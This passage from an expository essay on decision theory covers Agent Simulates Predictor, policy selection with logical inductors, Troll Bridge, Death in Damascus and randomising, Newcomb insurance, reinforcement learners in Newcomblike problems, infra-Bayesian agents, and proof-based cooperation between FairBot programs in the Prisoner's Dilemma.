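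Both cases rely on a lemma. Let B be a program that is certain to stop within a known number of steps and output 1 or 2. Then ZFC has a short proof that

B outputs 1 ⇔ PA proves that B outputs 1

The right-to-left direction holds because ZFC proves that everything PA proves is true. The left-to-right direction holds because B halts. If B outputs 1, writing out every step of the run in PA gives a proof that it does.

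Suppose first that the agent has ZFC and the length limit, while the predictor has PA and no limit.

1. The agent is certain to stop, so the lemma applies to it. It can prove that it will take one box if and only if PA proves that it will.
2. The predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves this. The agent can therefore prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000.
3. It searches for a way to get $1,001,000 and finds none. If it had found a proof that some act pays this much, it would have performed that act and received less, so ZFC would have proved something false.
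4. It then searches for $1,000,000. By the same reasoning it can't find a proof that two-boxing pays this, but it does find one for one-boxing, so it takes one box.
5. PA can trace the agent's run, so the predictor proves that the agent one-boxes and fills the box.

Now swap the proof systems, so that the predictor has ZFC and the limit, and the agent has PA and no limit.

1. The predictor is now certain to stop, so PA can trace its run. Whatever the predictor does with the box, the agent can prove it.
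2. If the box is full, the agent can prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. This is the first payoff it looks for, so it takes both boxes.
3. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that two-boxing leads to $1,000, and it finds no proof of anything better. Again it takes both boxes.
4. ZFC can prove all of this quickly without settling whether the box is full. The predictor therefore proves that the agent will two-box, and leaves the box empty.

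| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | ZFC, proofs up to length N | PA, every proof |
| Predictor | PA, every proof | ZFC, proofs up to length N |
| What the agent uses | The forecast will match its choice | What the forecast is |
| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Winnings | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is right in both cases. In *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* (2015), LaVictoire gets the same two results without any limit on proof length, so they don't depend on the choice of N. Both sides in that paper have oracles, and the side with weaker axioms has the more powerful one.

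In the winning case, the agent doesn't calculate the forecast, but its axioms guarantee that whatever the predictor proves about it will be true. In the losing case, the agent can calculate the forecast but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. This doubt may not justify taking both boxes, because the agent's conclusions are one-sided. It can prove that one-boxing would get it nothing but can't prove that it would get a million.

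Even if the agent with unlimited search had more trust, through an axiom saying that ZFC is reliable, it would not take only one box. It could still trace the predictor's run, and it would take both boxes whether that run ended with a full box or an empty one. To take only one box, the agent needs to trust the predictor and also to choose before it has calculated the forecast.

### Deciding early

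In 2012, Vladimir_Nesov proposed a way to stop an agent from proving what the predictor will do, using the same trick that the chicken rule uses to stop an agent from proving what it will do itself. Suppose the predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, using whatever computing power it has, and expects two-boxing if it fails. The agent adds a rule to its program: if it proves within its first M steps that the predictor expects one-boxing, it takes both boxes.

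The agent should never have to use this rule. If it did, the predictor would have proved that the agent one-boxes when it actually two-boxes, which can't happen if the predictor's axioms are sound. The agent therefore can't discover a favourable forecast in its first M steps. It may still be able to prove the conditional "if I take one box, the predictor predicts one-boxing", which is enough for it to prefer one-boxing.

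Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objected that the agent could always learn the forecast by running the predictor, so a proof of the forecast must exist and the agent would find it. Nesov replied that the agent decides before it gets that far. M is very small compared with what the agent could do if it kept going. Stopping early may also make the agent simple enough for the weak predictor to predict, so neither would have an advantage over the other.

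Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to protect in this way. Nesov had no complete answer, but suggested that the agent might do it for every fact it could. On this view, the agent controls any event that it can predict only by assuming something about its own choice. The proposal remains a sketch, and Nesov's list of open problems starts with proving that the agent and the predictor would both end up at one-boxing.

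### Ignoring what one has worked out

An agent that decides early avoids learning the forecast. Ideally, UDT would let the agent learn the forecast and still follow the policy that looked best beforehand, as it does with facts the agent observes. The second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is that nobody knew how to do this for facts an agent learns by calculating.

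In Garrabrant's example, the predictor has far more computing power than the agent, but only the agent knows the value of one bit, b. The predictor considers 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 if b had been 0.

The best policy is to take the $10 when b is 1 and the $5 when b is 0. On average this earns ½ × $110 + ½ × $5 = $57.50, compared with $10 for always taking the $10. But an agent that already knows b has no reason to follow this policy. If b is 1, its choice doesn't show how it would have acted if b were 0. If b is 0, there is no reward to win, and the agent loses $5 by taking the $5 instead of the $10. Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time.

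Garrabrant thinks such problems are common, in poker and wherever people keep secrets. Alice faced one when she hid her Low card. She had learned her card by looking at it, so UDT could go back to the probabilities she started with. A logical inductor, the market-like algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved statements, has no such starting point, because it doesn't reach its later beliefs by updating its earlier ones on evidence as probability theory prescribes.

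### Choosing a policy from an early state

Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, suggested a way around this obstacle. abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses one logical inductor at two stages of its thinking. If the agent has time n to decide, it follows these steps:

1. Run the inductor for a much shorter time f(n), such as the logarithm of n.
2. Use these early beliefs to choose a policy, which here means a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs and outputs an act.
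3. Run the inductor for the full time n and do what the policy says.

In Demski's version of ASP, the predictor is also a logical inductor, and it runs for a time g(n) that is shorter than n, so the agent can calculate the forecast exactly. But the agent chooses its policy at an early stage, f(n), and if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can calculate which policy the agent chose. At that stage, the agent doesn't know the forecast and can see that it depends on the policy, so it chooses to one-box and sticks to that policy once it can calculate the forecast. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can two-box slightly less than 5% of the time, which adds nearly $50 to its average winnings.

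The same method works for an agent whose creator ran it only after checking that it would plant flowers. The agent finds planting flowers a chore but would rather do it than never have existed. It will plant them if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists, but it will see no reason to if its beliefs include its own existence from the start.

Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick", because everything depends on f and there is no rule for choosing it. If f(n) is too large, the agent already knows the forecast when it picks its policy, and if f(n) is too small, its beliefs are still mostly nonsense. Richard Ngo later suggested using an even earlier state of the inductor to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, replied that extra stages can help in particular cases, but the earliest stage still has to act on poor beliefs.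 Soto thinks the trade-off is unavoidable in general, since the agent might need any given piece of information or might do better to ignore it.

Policy selection also seems to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge, whatever f is. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge. But a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only as a random experiment, and it then gets 0. The argument resembles the one about the $5 and $10 bills:

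1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to 0.
2. It would then never choose to cross, so if it does cross, it must be experimenting.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to 0.
4. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it.

The agent stays put, although it could have crossed safely on purpose. A smaller f only makes the early inductor find this proof later. Demski presented the argument as a sketch. Paul Christiano doubted that it works, and Demski agreed that it needed more careful checking.

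### Learning to be predictable

Vanessa Kosoy thinks ASP looks hard partly because it starts from a wrong assumption about what the agent knows. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy argued that an agent has to learn how the predictor behaves, so a theory of choice shouldn't give it a complete model of the world at the start. An agent that faces Newcomb's problem many times and repeats whatever has paid well will end up one-boxing, because one-boxing earns more.

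Demski asked what would happen if the predictor were much slower than the agent. Kosoy answered that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent finds out that one-boxing for long enough fills the box, but if the predictor only studies the agent's code, the agent will settle on two-boxing.

Demski wasn't satisfied, because the agent might care very little about later rounds. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, one-boxing costs the agent $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round, so the agent will two-box if it values money in the next round at less than a thousandth of money today. Kosoy thought such an agent should two-box, since it prefers the short-term gain. But Demski pointed out that even this agent would do better in the first round if the predictor could tell that it was a one-boxer. The agent could make its decision early in its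 deliberation, where a slower predictor could see it, and could learn the value of doing so by practising on smaller problems.

Kosoy found this reasonable and described how an agent might learn it. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate what the agent will do. The simulation succeeds as long as the agent runs no program that is too computationally demanding for the predictor to copy. If it fails, the predictor assumes that the agent will two-box. The agent can then learn from experience that the million will be there if it runs no such programs and takes one box. It could also learn exactly how the forecast depends on its state, but that knowledge alone guarantees it only $1,000. The agent therefore learns to prefer not to calculate the forecast.

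This is Nesov's early decision again, except that the agent discovers it by trial instead of having a designer write it in. It is probably the most practical of the repairs, but it needs many encounters with predictors of the same kind, and ASP as Drescher posed it happens only once.

### When should an agent trust its later self?

Demski has continued to work on the one-off case. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust between two agents, or between one agent at two times. The first trusts the second if it wouldn't want to change how the second decides, even given the chance. An agent that follows CDT and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor doesn't trust its later self in this sense, because it would rather turn itself into a one-boxer. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that follows UDT never strictly prefers to rewrite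 itself.

The proofs don't yet cover agents that learn by calculating. Demski and colleagues use a problem called counterfactual mugging to explain what such agents would need. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so an agent following UDT pays even after it has seen heads.

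A UDT agent ignores information only when the predictor ignores it too. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that chance is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent could have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay as if the coin were fair.

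An agent in ASP should treat its calculations the same way, using everything it has worked out about arithmetic and money and setting aside only the forecast. Demski and colleagues list several reasons why this is hard. A logical inductor's first beliefs are close to arbitrary, so there is no sensible starting point to return to. It is also unclear what counts as an observation when an agent changes its mind by thinking for longer. One could count its whole set of beliefs as the observation, but a statement listing them all is too long for the inductor to have given it a probability. Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished method for dealing with the length. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would give a workable version of UDT, but they haven't proved it.

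A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes one of their strongest assumptions, that an agent can judge how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. The agent's estimates may fall short, provided the shortfall averages out to zero as the agent learns. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, Demski is also studying when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific progress and the other represents progress by AI.

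### Is the problem fair?

Perhaps a good decision theory doesn't have to solve ASP. No theory can do well in every imaginable problem, since a predictor could, for example, read the agent's code and leave the box empty for anyone who follows UDT. Researchers therefore ask only that a theory do well in fair problems. A problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what agents do, or would do, and not on the algorithm that leads them to do it. In an example from Demski and colleagues, it is fair to punish agents for walking east, because any agent can walk another way, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++ instead of Python.

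Newcomb's original problem passes this test if the predictor is accurate about everyone, because any agent that would one-box finds the million. Chris_Leong doubts that ASP passes it. Two programs might both take one box, one immediately and the other after running the predictor and thinking for a long time. The weak predictor can foresee the first program's choice but perhaps not the second's, so the programs may get different amounts for the same choice.

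The replies to Chris_Leong disagreed about whether ASP is fair. One participant had defined three classes of fair problem, which turned out to be equivalent, and none of them included ASP. Another imagined a long series of ASP problems in which the predictor is a logical inductor that has the outcomes of all the earlier ones. It would eventually learn any consistent policy, whatever code produced it, so only the policy would matter. That seems right for the series, but the series makes ASP fair by giving the predictor a record of behaviour to learn from, which the one-off problem lacks.

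Chris_Leong suspected that a theory which did well in ASP would have to do badly on other problems. A participant answered that an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faced and then apply whichever theory suited it. But identifying the problem also takes calculation. If the agent discovers the prediction while doing so, or thinks for so long that the predictor can no longer follow its reasoning, it has already lost the advantage it sought.

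ASP is still different from a problem designed to defeat one particular theory. In an anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor runs a fixed decision theory, whoever the agent is, and penalises the agent for making the same choice as that theory. Suppose there are two buttons, and the predictor puts $100 behind the one that theory X wouldn't press. A follower of X never gets the money, while an agent that does the opposite of X always does. The problem is a form of diagonal argument. It is fair in the narrow sense that everyone who presses the same button gets the same amount. If X tosses a fair coin and the predictor can't foresee the result, no agent has an advantage over any other.

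A harsher version compares the agent's own program with X and penalises the agent if the two choose in the same way. Agents can escape this penalty if all their copies share a random password that the predictor can't see, but then the predictor can no longer predict them well. The predictor in ASP instead applies the same rule to every agent, whatever theory it follows, and a UDT agent would get the million if it could settle on one-boxing before finishing its calculation.

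Kosoy's doubt about ASP concerns how weak the predictor can be. Kosoy once joked about a predictor that, in Newcomb's terms, is a one-line program that leaves the box empty, with the attached explanation that it does so only because it knows the agent will take both boxes. Demski agreed that an agent shouldn't sacrifice anything for a predictor like that. A reasonable test is whether the predictor would have filled the box for an agent that took one box after a short calculation. Drescher's predictor would have recognised such an agent and filled the box, but the one-line program would still have left it empty.

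## Unstable choices, randomising and learning by trial

Newcomb's predictor rewards agents for being predictable, but other predictors punish them for it. An agent who faces one of these may find that each option looks worse the more she leans towards it. The standard example comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised because their appointment was in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* has a version of the story, but the web page *Death in Damascus* describes the story as undoubtedly much older.

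Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions. A person dies only if the book correctly states which city they will be in at the appointed time. The man knows he has an appointment tomorrow, but not where.

### Why neither city looks safe

Let p be the agent's probability that Death will be in Damascus, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. Her choice can't change the book, so under CDT

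U(flee to Aleppo) = p

U(stay in Damascus) = 1 − p

In Newcomb's problem, CDT favours two-boxing whatever the agent believes about the opaque box. Here, by contrast, its recommendation depends on p, which depends on what she expects to do. If she is sure she will stay, p is close to 1 and fleeing looks better. If she is sure she will flee, p is close to 0 and staying looks better. The two acts have the same value only when p is ½.

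*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) works through a version in which Death is never wrong, life is worth $1,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. An agent who starts out 90% sure that she will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. This inclines her to flee, so she thinks it more likely that Death is in Aleppo and calculates again. If she changes her mind gradually, she settles on a 0.5005 probability of staying, where both acts are worth $499.50.

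Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do then. According to Lu's *On Dicing with Death*, Harper would have her choose at random with those probabilities, while Joyce would let her pick either city for no particular reason. Plommer's *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) argues that defences of CDT which end in a "mixed" decision often calculate expected utility incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach. An agent who chooses at random will pay $1 to flee almost half the time, although she knows that this Death will meet her wherever she goes. If she followed EDT, she would stay and keep the dollar.

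The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability as a test for choices in problems like these, according to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. Write Uₐ(b) for the value of act b to an agent who is sure she will do act a. Then a is ratifiable if

Uₐ(a) ≥ Uₐ(b) for every available act b

Under CDT, two-boxing passes this test and one-boxing fails it, because two-boxing looks $1,000 better to an agent whichever option she is sure she will choose. In Death in Damascus, going to either city fails the test.

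### Whether the predictor can foresee the coin

Suppose Death is right 99% of the time about people who simply choose a city, so they survive 1% of the time. An agent who tosses a fair coin that Death can't foresee survives 50% of the time, because wherever he waits, the coin sends her to the other city half the time. Tossing this coin is also ratifiable if it is free, since both cities look equally dangerous to an agent who is sure she will toss it. If Death can foresee how the coin will land, her chance of survival falls back to 1%.

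A method can seem random to the agent and still be predictable. Neal imagines someone who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She probably doesn't know the answer until she does the sum, but a predictor that simulates her can do the same sum. Nobody could work out the result of a truly indeterministic coin toss in advance.

Randomising is less useful in Newcomb's problem, where the agent usually wants the predictor to foresee her choice. She could, however, gain a few cents by randomising against a predictor that runs several simulations.

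### Paying for the coin

In a 2014 paper, Ahmed used an unpredictable coin to argue against CDT. A merchant in Damascus offers to toss one for the agent for a small fee, d. Death can foresee whether she will accept and which city she will choose if she doesn't, but not how the coin will land. If survival is worth 10, the values under CDT are

U(flee) = 10p

U(stay) = 10(1 − p)

U(toss) = 5 − d

The first two values add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. Under CDT, tossing the coin is therefore never the best act, however small the fee. Under EDT, if Death is right 99% of the time, choosing a city is worth 0.1, so the agent should accept any fee below 4.9. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false because it never recommends paying even a small fee to escape almost certain death.

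Soares and Levinstein agree that she should buy the coin. Under FDT, if she supposes that her decision procedure outputs "Aleppo", she must also suppose that Death is waiting there.

They add an example in which she can also climb Mount Olympus. Death again foresees where she will go. Dying on Olympus is worth $500 to her after the cost of the climb, because she gets to talk to the gods, while surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, staying in Damascus or going to Aleppo would have been better than climbing, so no standard version of CDT recommends climbing. CDT's followers die in one of the cities and get nothing, while followers of EDT and FDT get $500. The example is unlikely to persuade causal decision theorists, who already accept that one-boxers end up richer.

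### How causal decision theorists reply

Lu mainly replies that the agent doesn't need the merchant's coin, because she can toss her own or let her indecision settle the matter, and that CDT correctly implies she shouldn't pay for something she can get free. Ahmed's example therefore works only if Death can predict how her indecision will end but not how the merchant's coin will land.

Lu doubts that such a Death makes sense. Lu argues that records of her past behaviour wouldn't help him much, because she has never been in this situation before. Lu also argues that simulating her deliberation would only take him to the point where she is evenly torn. This second argument seems mistaken, because a detailed enough simulation would also copy whatever breaks the tie, just as it would copy the sum of the digits in her phone number. If her brain settles ties by a deterministic process and the coin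 is truly random, Death could foresee how she would break the tie but not how the coin would land.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks, both against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches her movements until she kicks, she should use the gadget. If he predicts her shot when she steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would scar her without helping her score, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper. But suppose the second goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary kicks and can't foresee what the gadget will do. Then kickers who use it score half the time, and the others score 1% of the time. A follower of EDT would use it against both goalkeepers, so the comparison won't settle the dispute.

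Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* argues that Ahmed's example favours EDT only against one kind of Death. The table shows the average payoffs, assuming that survival is worth 10 and that a follower of CDT stays equally inclined towards each option until something makes her choose one.

| What Death can foresee | Under CDT | Under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how her indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
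| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How her indecision ends only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better when Death can't foresee how the agent's indecision will end, though an EDT agent could do equally well by treating "stay undecided" as one of her options. EDT does better when Death can foresee how the indecision will end but not how the coin will land, as in Ahmed's example.

Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision in that case. An agent who is evenly torn can be sure she will die if Death knows how her indecision will end, while going straight to either city seems to give her an even chance of surviving. She therefore leans towards one city, which then looks worse. She cannot settle on tossing the coin either, because once she is sure she will toss it, going straight to a city seems to offer the same chance without the fee. So no choice and no state of indecision is ratifiable.

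Schwarz suggests that CDT may give no recommendation here, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. One possible rule is to pick the option that looks best to an agent who has settled on it, which here means tossing the coin. This is the answer Ahmed wanted, but CDT doesn't give it without the added rule. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, thinks risk aversion can explain some unstable problems but not all of Ahmed's example, and regards the right causal response to pure instability as an open problem.

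### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed also devised a two-stage problem called Newcomb insurance, which Neal examines in detail. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor's accuracy, R, is above 0.75.

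| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the forecast was, each plan that bets "right" earns $50 less than the plan that takes the other number of boxes and bets "wrong". An agent who uses CDT to compare whole plans will therefore never bet "right". But once she has chosen her boxes, betting "right" is worth

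25R − 75(1 − R) = 100R − 75

which is positive, so CDT now tells her to bet "right". If she follows CDT one step at a time, she carries out a plan that CDT would have rejected at the start. Two-boxers often complain that one-boxers pass up a sure extra $1,000. Ahmed's point is that followers of CDT pass up a sure extra $50 here, so the complaint can't be a reason to prefer CDT.

If she instead tries to keep to a whole plan, she must choose between the two plans that bet "wrong". The one-box plan pays $75 for certain. The two-box plan has an expected value of 200p − 25 dollars, where p is her probability that the predictor expected one-boxing. Suppose R is 0.8. If she is sure she will take two boxes, p is 0.2 and the two-box plan is worth $15, so she prefers the one-box plan. If she is sure she will take one box, p is 0.8 and the two-box plan is worth $135, so she prefers that plan. She keeps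 changing her mind, as she did in Damascus.

To work out what such an agent would actually do, Neal gives her a button that switches a display between "1" and "2". When a hidden timer runs out, the number on display becomes her choice. An agent following CDT would press the button again and again, and her final choice would depend on exactly when she last pressed it, making it in effect a coin toss. A predictor that can't foresee the last press has only an even chance of being right about her, so an accuracy above 0.75 is impossible. To do better, it would have to simulate even her stray thoughts, such as those about dinner. Neal concludes that no realistic predictor could create this problem.

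A predictor could still be right about 80% of the population if few people reasoned this way. But an agent who notices that she keeps changing her mind would have no reason to apply the 80% figure to herself, and the argument for betting "right" depends on her doing so.

If the predictor fully simulates her, she may be the simulation, and the problem becomes easier. Suppose she is nearly sure that the other instance will take one box and bet "right". Doing the same is then worth about $125, averaged over the possibilities that she is real or simulated, and no other plan is worth more than $100. Taking one box and betting "right" is the only ratifiable plan, and EDT also recommends it. However, Neal doubts that a simulation could stay accurate during such unstable deliberation, when the smallest error might change the outcome.

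### What repetition adds

Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem rule out playing it repeatedly, because an agent who will meet the predictor again has a reason to influence its later predictions. Her choice today can cause a box to be full tomorrow, and that effect matters even under CDT. Repetition also lets her learn from experience things like how accurate the predictor is and whether it can predict a coin flip, which have to be stipulated in a one-off problem.

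Kosoy expected an agent that repeats whatever has brought high rewards to end up one-boxing. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, show that this depends on what the predictor can foresee and on how the agent learns. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards. The paper studies value-based programs, which estimate the average reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate.

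In the usual theory, the reward depends on the situation and the act. Bell and colleagues let it also depend on the program's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act. In their example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may bring the higher reward. But if other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of these cars and make their journeys longer.

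Their version of Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the program one-boxes with probability π, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability π. The opaque prize is 10 and the transparent one is 5, so the average rewards are

one-boxing: 10π

two-boxing: 10π + 5

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing under every policy. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5π, which is highest when the program always one-boxes. A value-based learner two-boxes more often over time because two-boxing has given it more reward. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the learner's average reward falls towards 5, although always one-boxing would have given it 10.

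### Why these learners settle only on ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem about such learners. Suppose a learner settles on a policy, its estimates become accurate for that policy, and it eventually almost always takes the act with the highest estimate. Then every act it still takes must be among the best available given that policy, since otherwise its estimates would eventually lead it to switch to a better act. This means the learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, so the learner can't settle on the best policy.

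The theorem assumes that the learner keeps trying every act. A learner that stops exploring while it is one-boxing might keep one-boxing, because it no longer collects evidence about two-boxing. In some problems, even stopping at a lucky moment can't lead the learner to the best policy. Suppose one act always earns 1 more than the other, but both lose 100(π − ½)², where π is the probability of choosing the better act. The best policy is to choose the better act 50.5% of the time. A learner that keeps using both acts will notice that one earns more and choose it more often, so it can't settle on that mixture.

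These learners end up two-boxing because the predictor predicts their probabilities but not their individual acts, much as random exploration misled the agent in Garrabrant's example. If the predictor could reliably predict every act, including random ones, these learners would learn to one-box, as Kosoy expected.

### Learners that never settle

If rewards change continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also the best policy. One common type of learner takes the act with the highest estimated reward, except for occasional random experiments. It never gives the two cities equal probability, so it can't settle on this policy.

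Bell and colleagues also tested softmax learners, which choose acts with higher estimates more often but not always. How much they randomise depends on a setting called the temperature, which falls over time. In the test, meeting Death in Aleppo gave a reward of 5 instead of 0, so the best policy was to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Over thousands of simulated runs, the learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

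The learners did worse at a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scored 1 and a loss scored -10. The opponent chose each move with the same probability as the learner. In five runs with each type of learner, neither the softmax learners nor the simpler ones seemed to settle, and the simpler ones went through longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither type ever settles in this game. They prove that softmax learners almost surely never settle in another problem with three acts.

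A learner could avoid the trouble in Newcomb's problem by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single acts. It would find that always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. The earlier studies that Bell and colleagues cite usually show such learners ending up with the best policy they consider. It isn't yet clear how practical this approach would be in more complicated problems.

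### Planning for the worst case

An agent that knows how the predictor responds to its policy can compare policies without trying them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple agent of this kind. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop for agents whose world is too complex for any of their models to be exactly right. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every model a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also keep a set of models M without saying how likely each one is. It judges a policy by the model in which the policy does worst:

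value(policy) = min over m in M of E(reward | m, policy)

It then chooses the policy with the highest value.

In Aryal and colleagues' Newcomb test, the transparent box contained $1 and the opaque one $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy R read the agent's probability π of one-boxing and predicted one-boxing with probability π(2R − 1) + (1 − R). Always one-boxing is the best policy when R is above 0.55, and always two-boxing when it is below. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy. Aryal and colleagues say it also found the best policies in Death in Damascus, some of which require randomising.

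These results provide little evidence about learning or worst-case planning. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty about which model was right. The agent succeeded because it compared policies and knew how each would affect the forecast, much as an agent following UDT would. Aryal and colleagues also say the agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they only discuss what CDT and EDT would recommend, and they acknowledge that EDT also one-boxes.

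They did run Bayesian agents for comparison in a different test without a predictor. The agents chose repeatedly between two slot machines that paid 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better machine also had a small chance of costing 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured how far each agent's expected earnings fell short of the best possible.

When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median shortfall of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent that knew the odds. A Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were risky had a shortfall of about 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a shortfall of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew the odds.

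Worst-case planning would make a difference in the Newcomb test if the agent didn't know the predictor's accuracy. Suppose it knew only that R was between 0.5 and 0.9. On average, always one-boxing would earn at least $5, and always two-boxing at least $2. But if the agent tossed a coin, the predictor would fill the box half the time whatever its accuracy, and the agent would average $5.50. No other policy guarantees as much, so the infra-Bayesian agent would toss the coin.

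## Agents and predictors that model each other

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice, and the agent can at most work out the forecast. If both sides forecast each other and act on the result, each forecast depends on the other. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one player's winnings in the version from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022).

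| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 4 | 1 |

This Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoff structure as Newcomb's problem, with smaller prizes. For each player, the other's cooperation corresponds to a full opaque box worth 3, and her own defection corresponds to taking a transparent box worth 1. Cooperating is therefore equivalent to one-boxing, and each player is both an agent facing a predictor and the predictor the other player faces. If both players follow causal decision theory (CDT), they defect and get 1 each.

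Now suppose that each player submits a program, which reads the other program's code and then chooses. A pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Researchers found in the 1980s that two copies of the simple program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect" are an equilibrium in which both cooperate. But if one copy has an extra space in its code, both defect. A program that runs the other one and copies its choice wouldn't be affected by such details, but two of these would simulate each other forever.

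### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the simulation with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths.

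Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent for two FairBots. Löb's theorem, which also explains why an agent took $5 instead of $10, determines which outcome occurs. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates and B the statement that FairBot 2 does, and write □ for "is provable".

1. By the design of the programs, □A → B and □B → A.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true. This gives □(A and B) → (A and B), and Peano arithmetic can prove it from the programs' code.
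3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.
4. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

Neither program runs the other, so there is no regress. The two can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms, as long as both sets are strong enough to support this argument.

The programs cooperate because they search for proofs of cooperation. If two programs each defected when they could prove that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, both would defect, because the logic is the same with the labels swapped. Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, compares the proof to a self-fulfilling prophecy and suggests that a designer should set up the good prophecy.

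FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, since FairBot could have got 4 instead of 3 by defecting. In Newcomb's terms, the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, so the agent should take both boxes. They compare the unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't. People don't feel obliged to repay the virus for this by infecting their friends.

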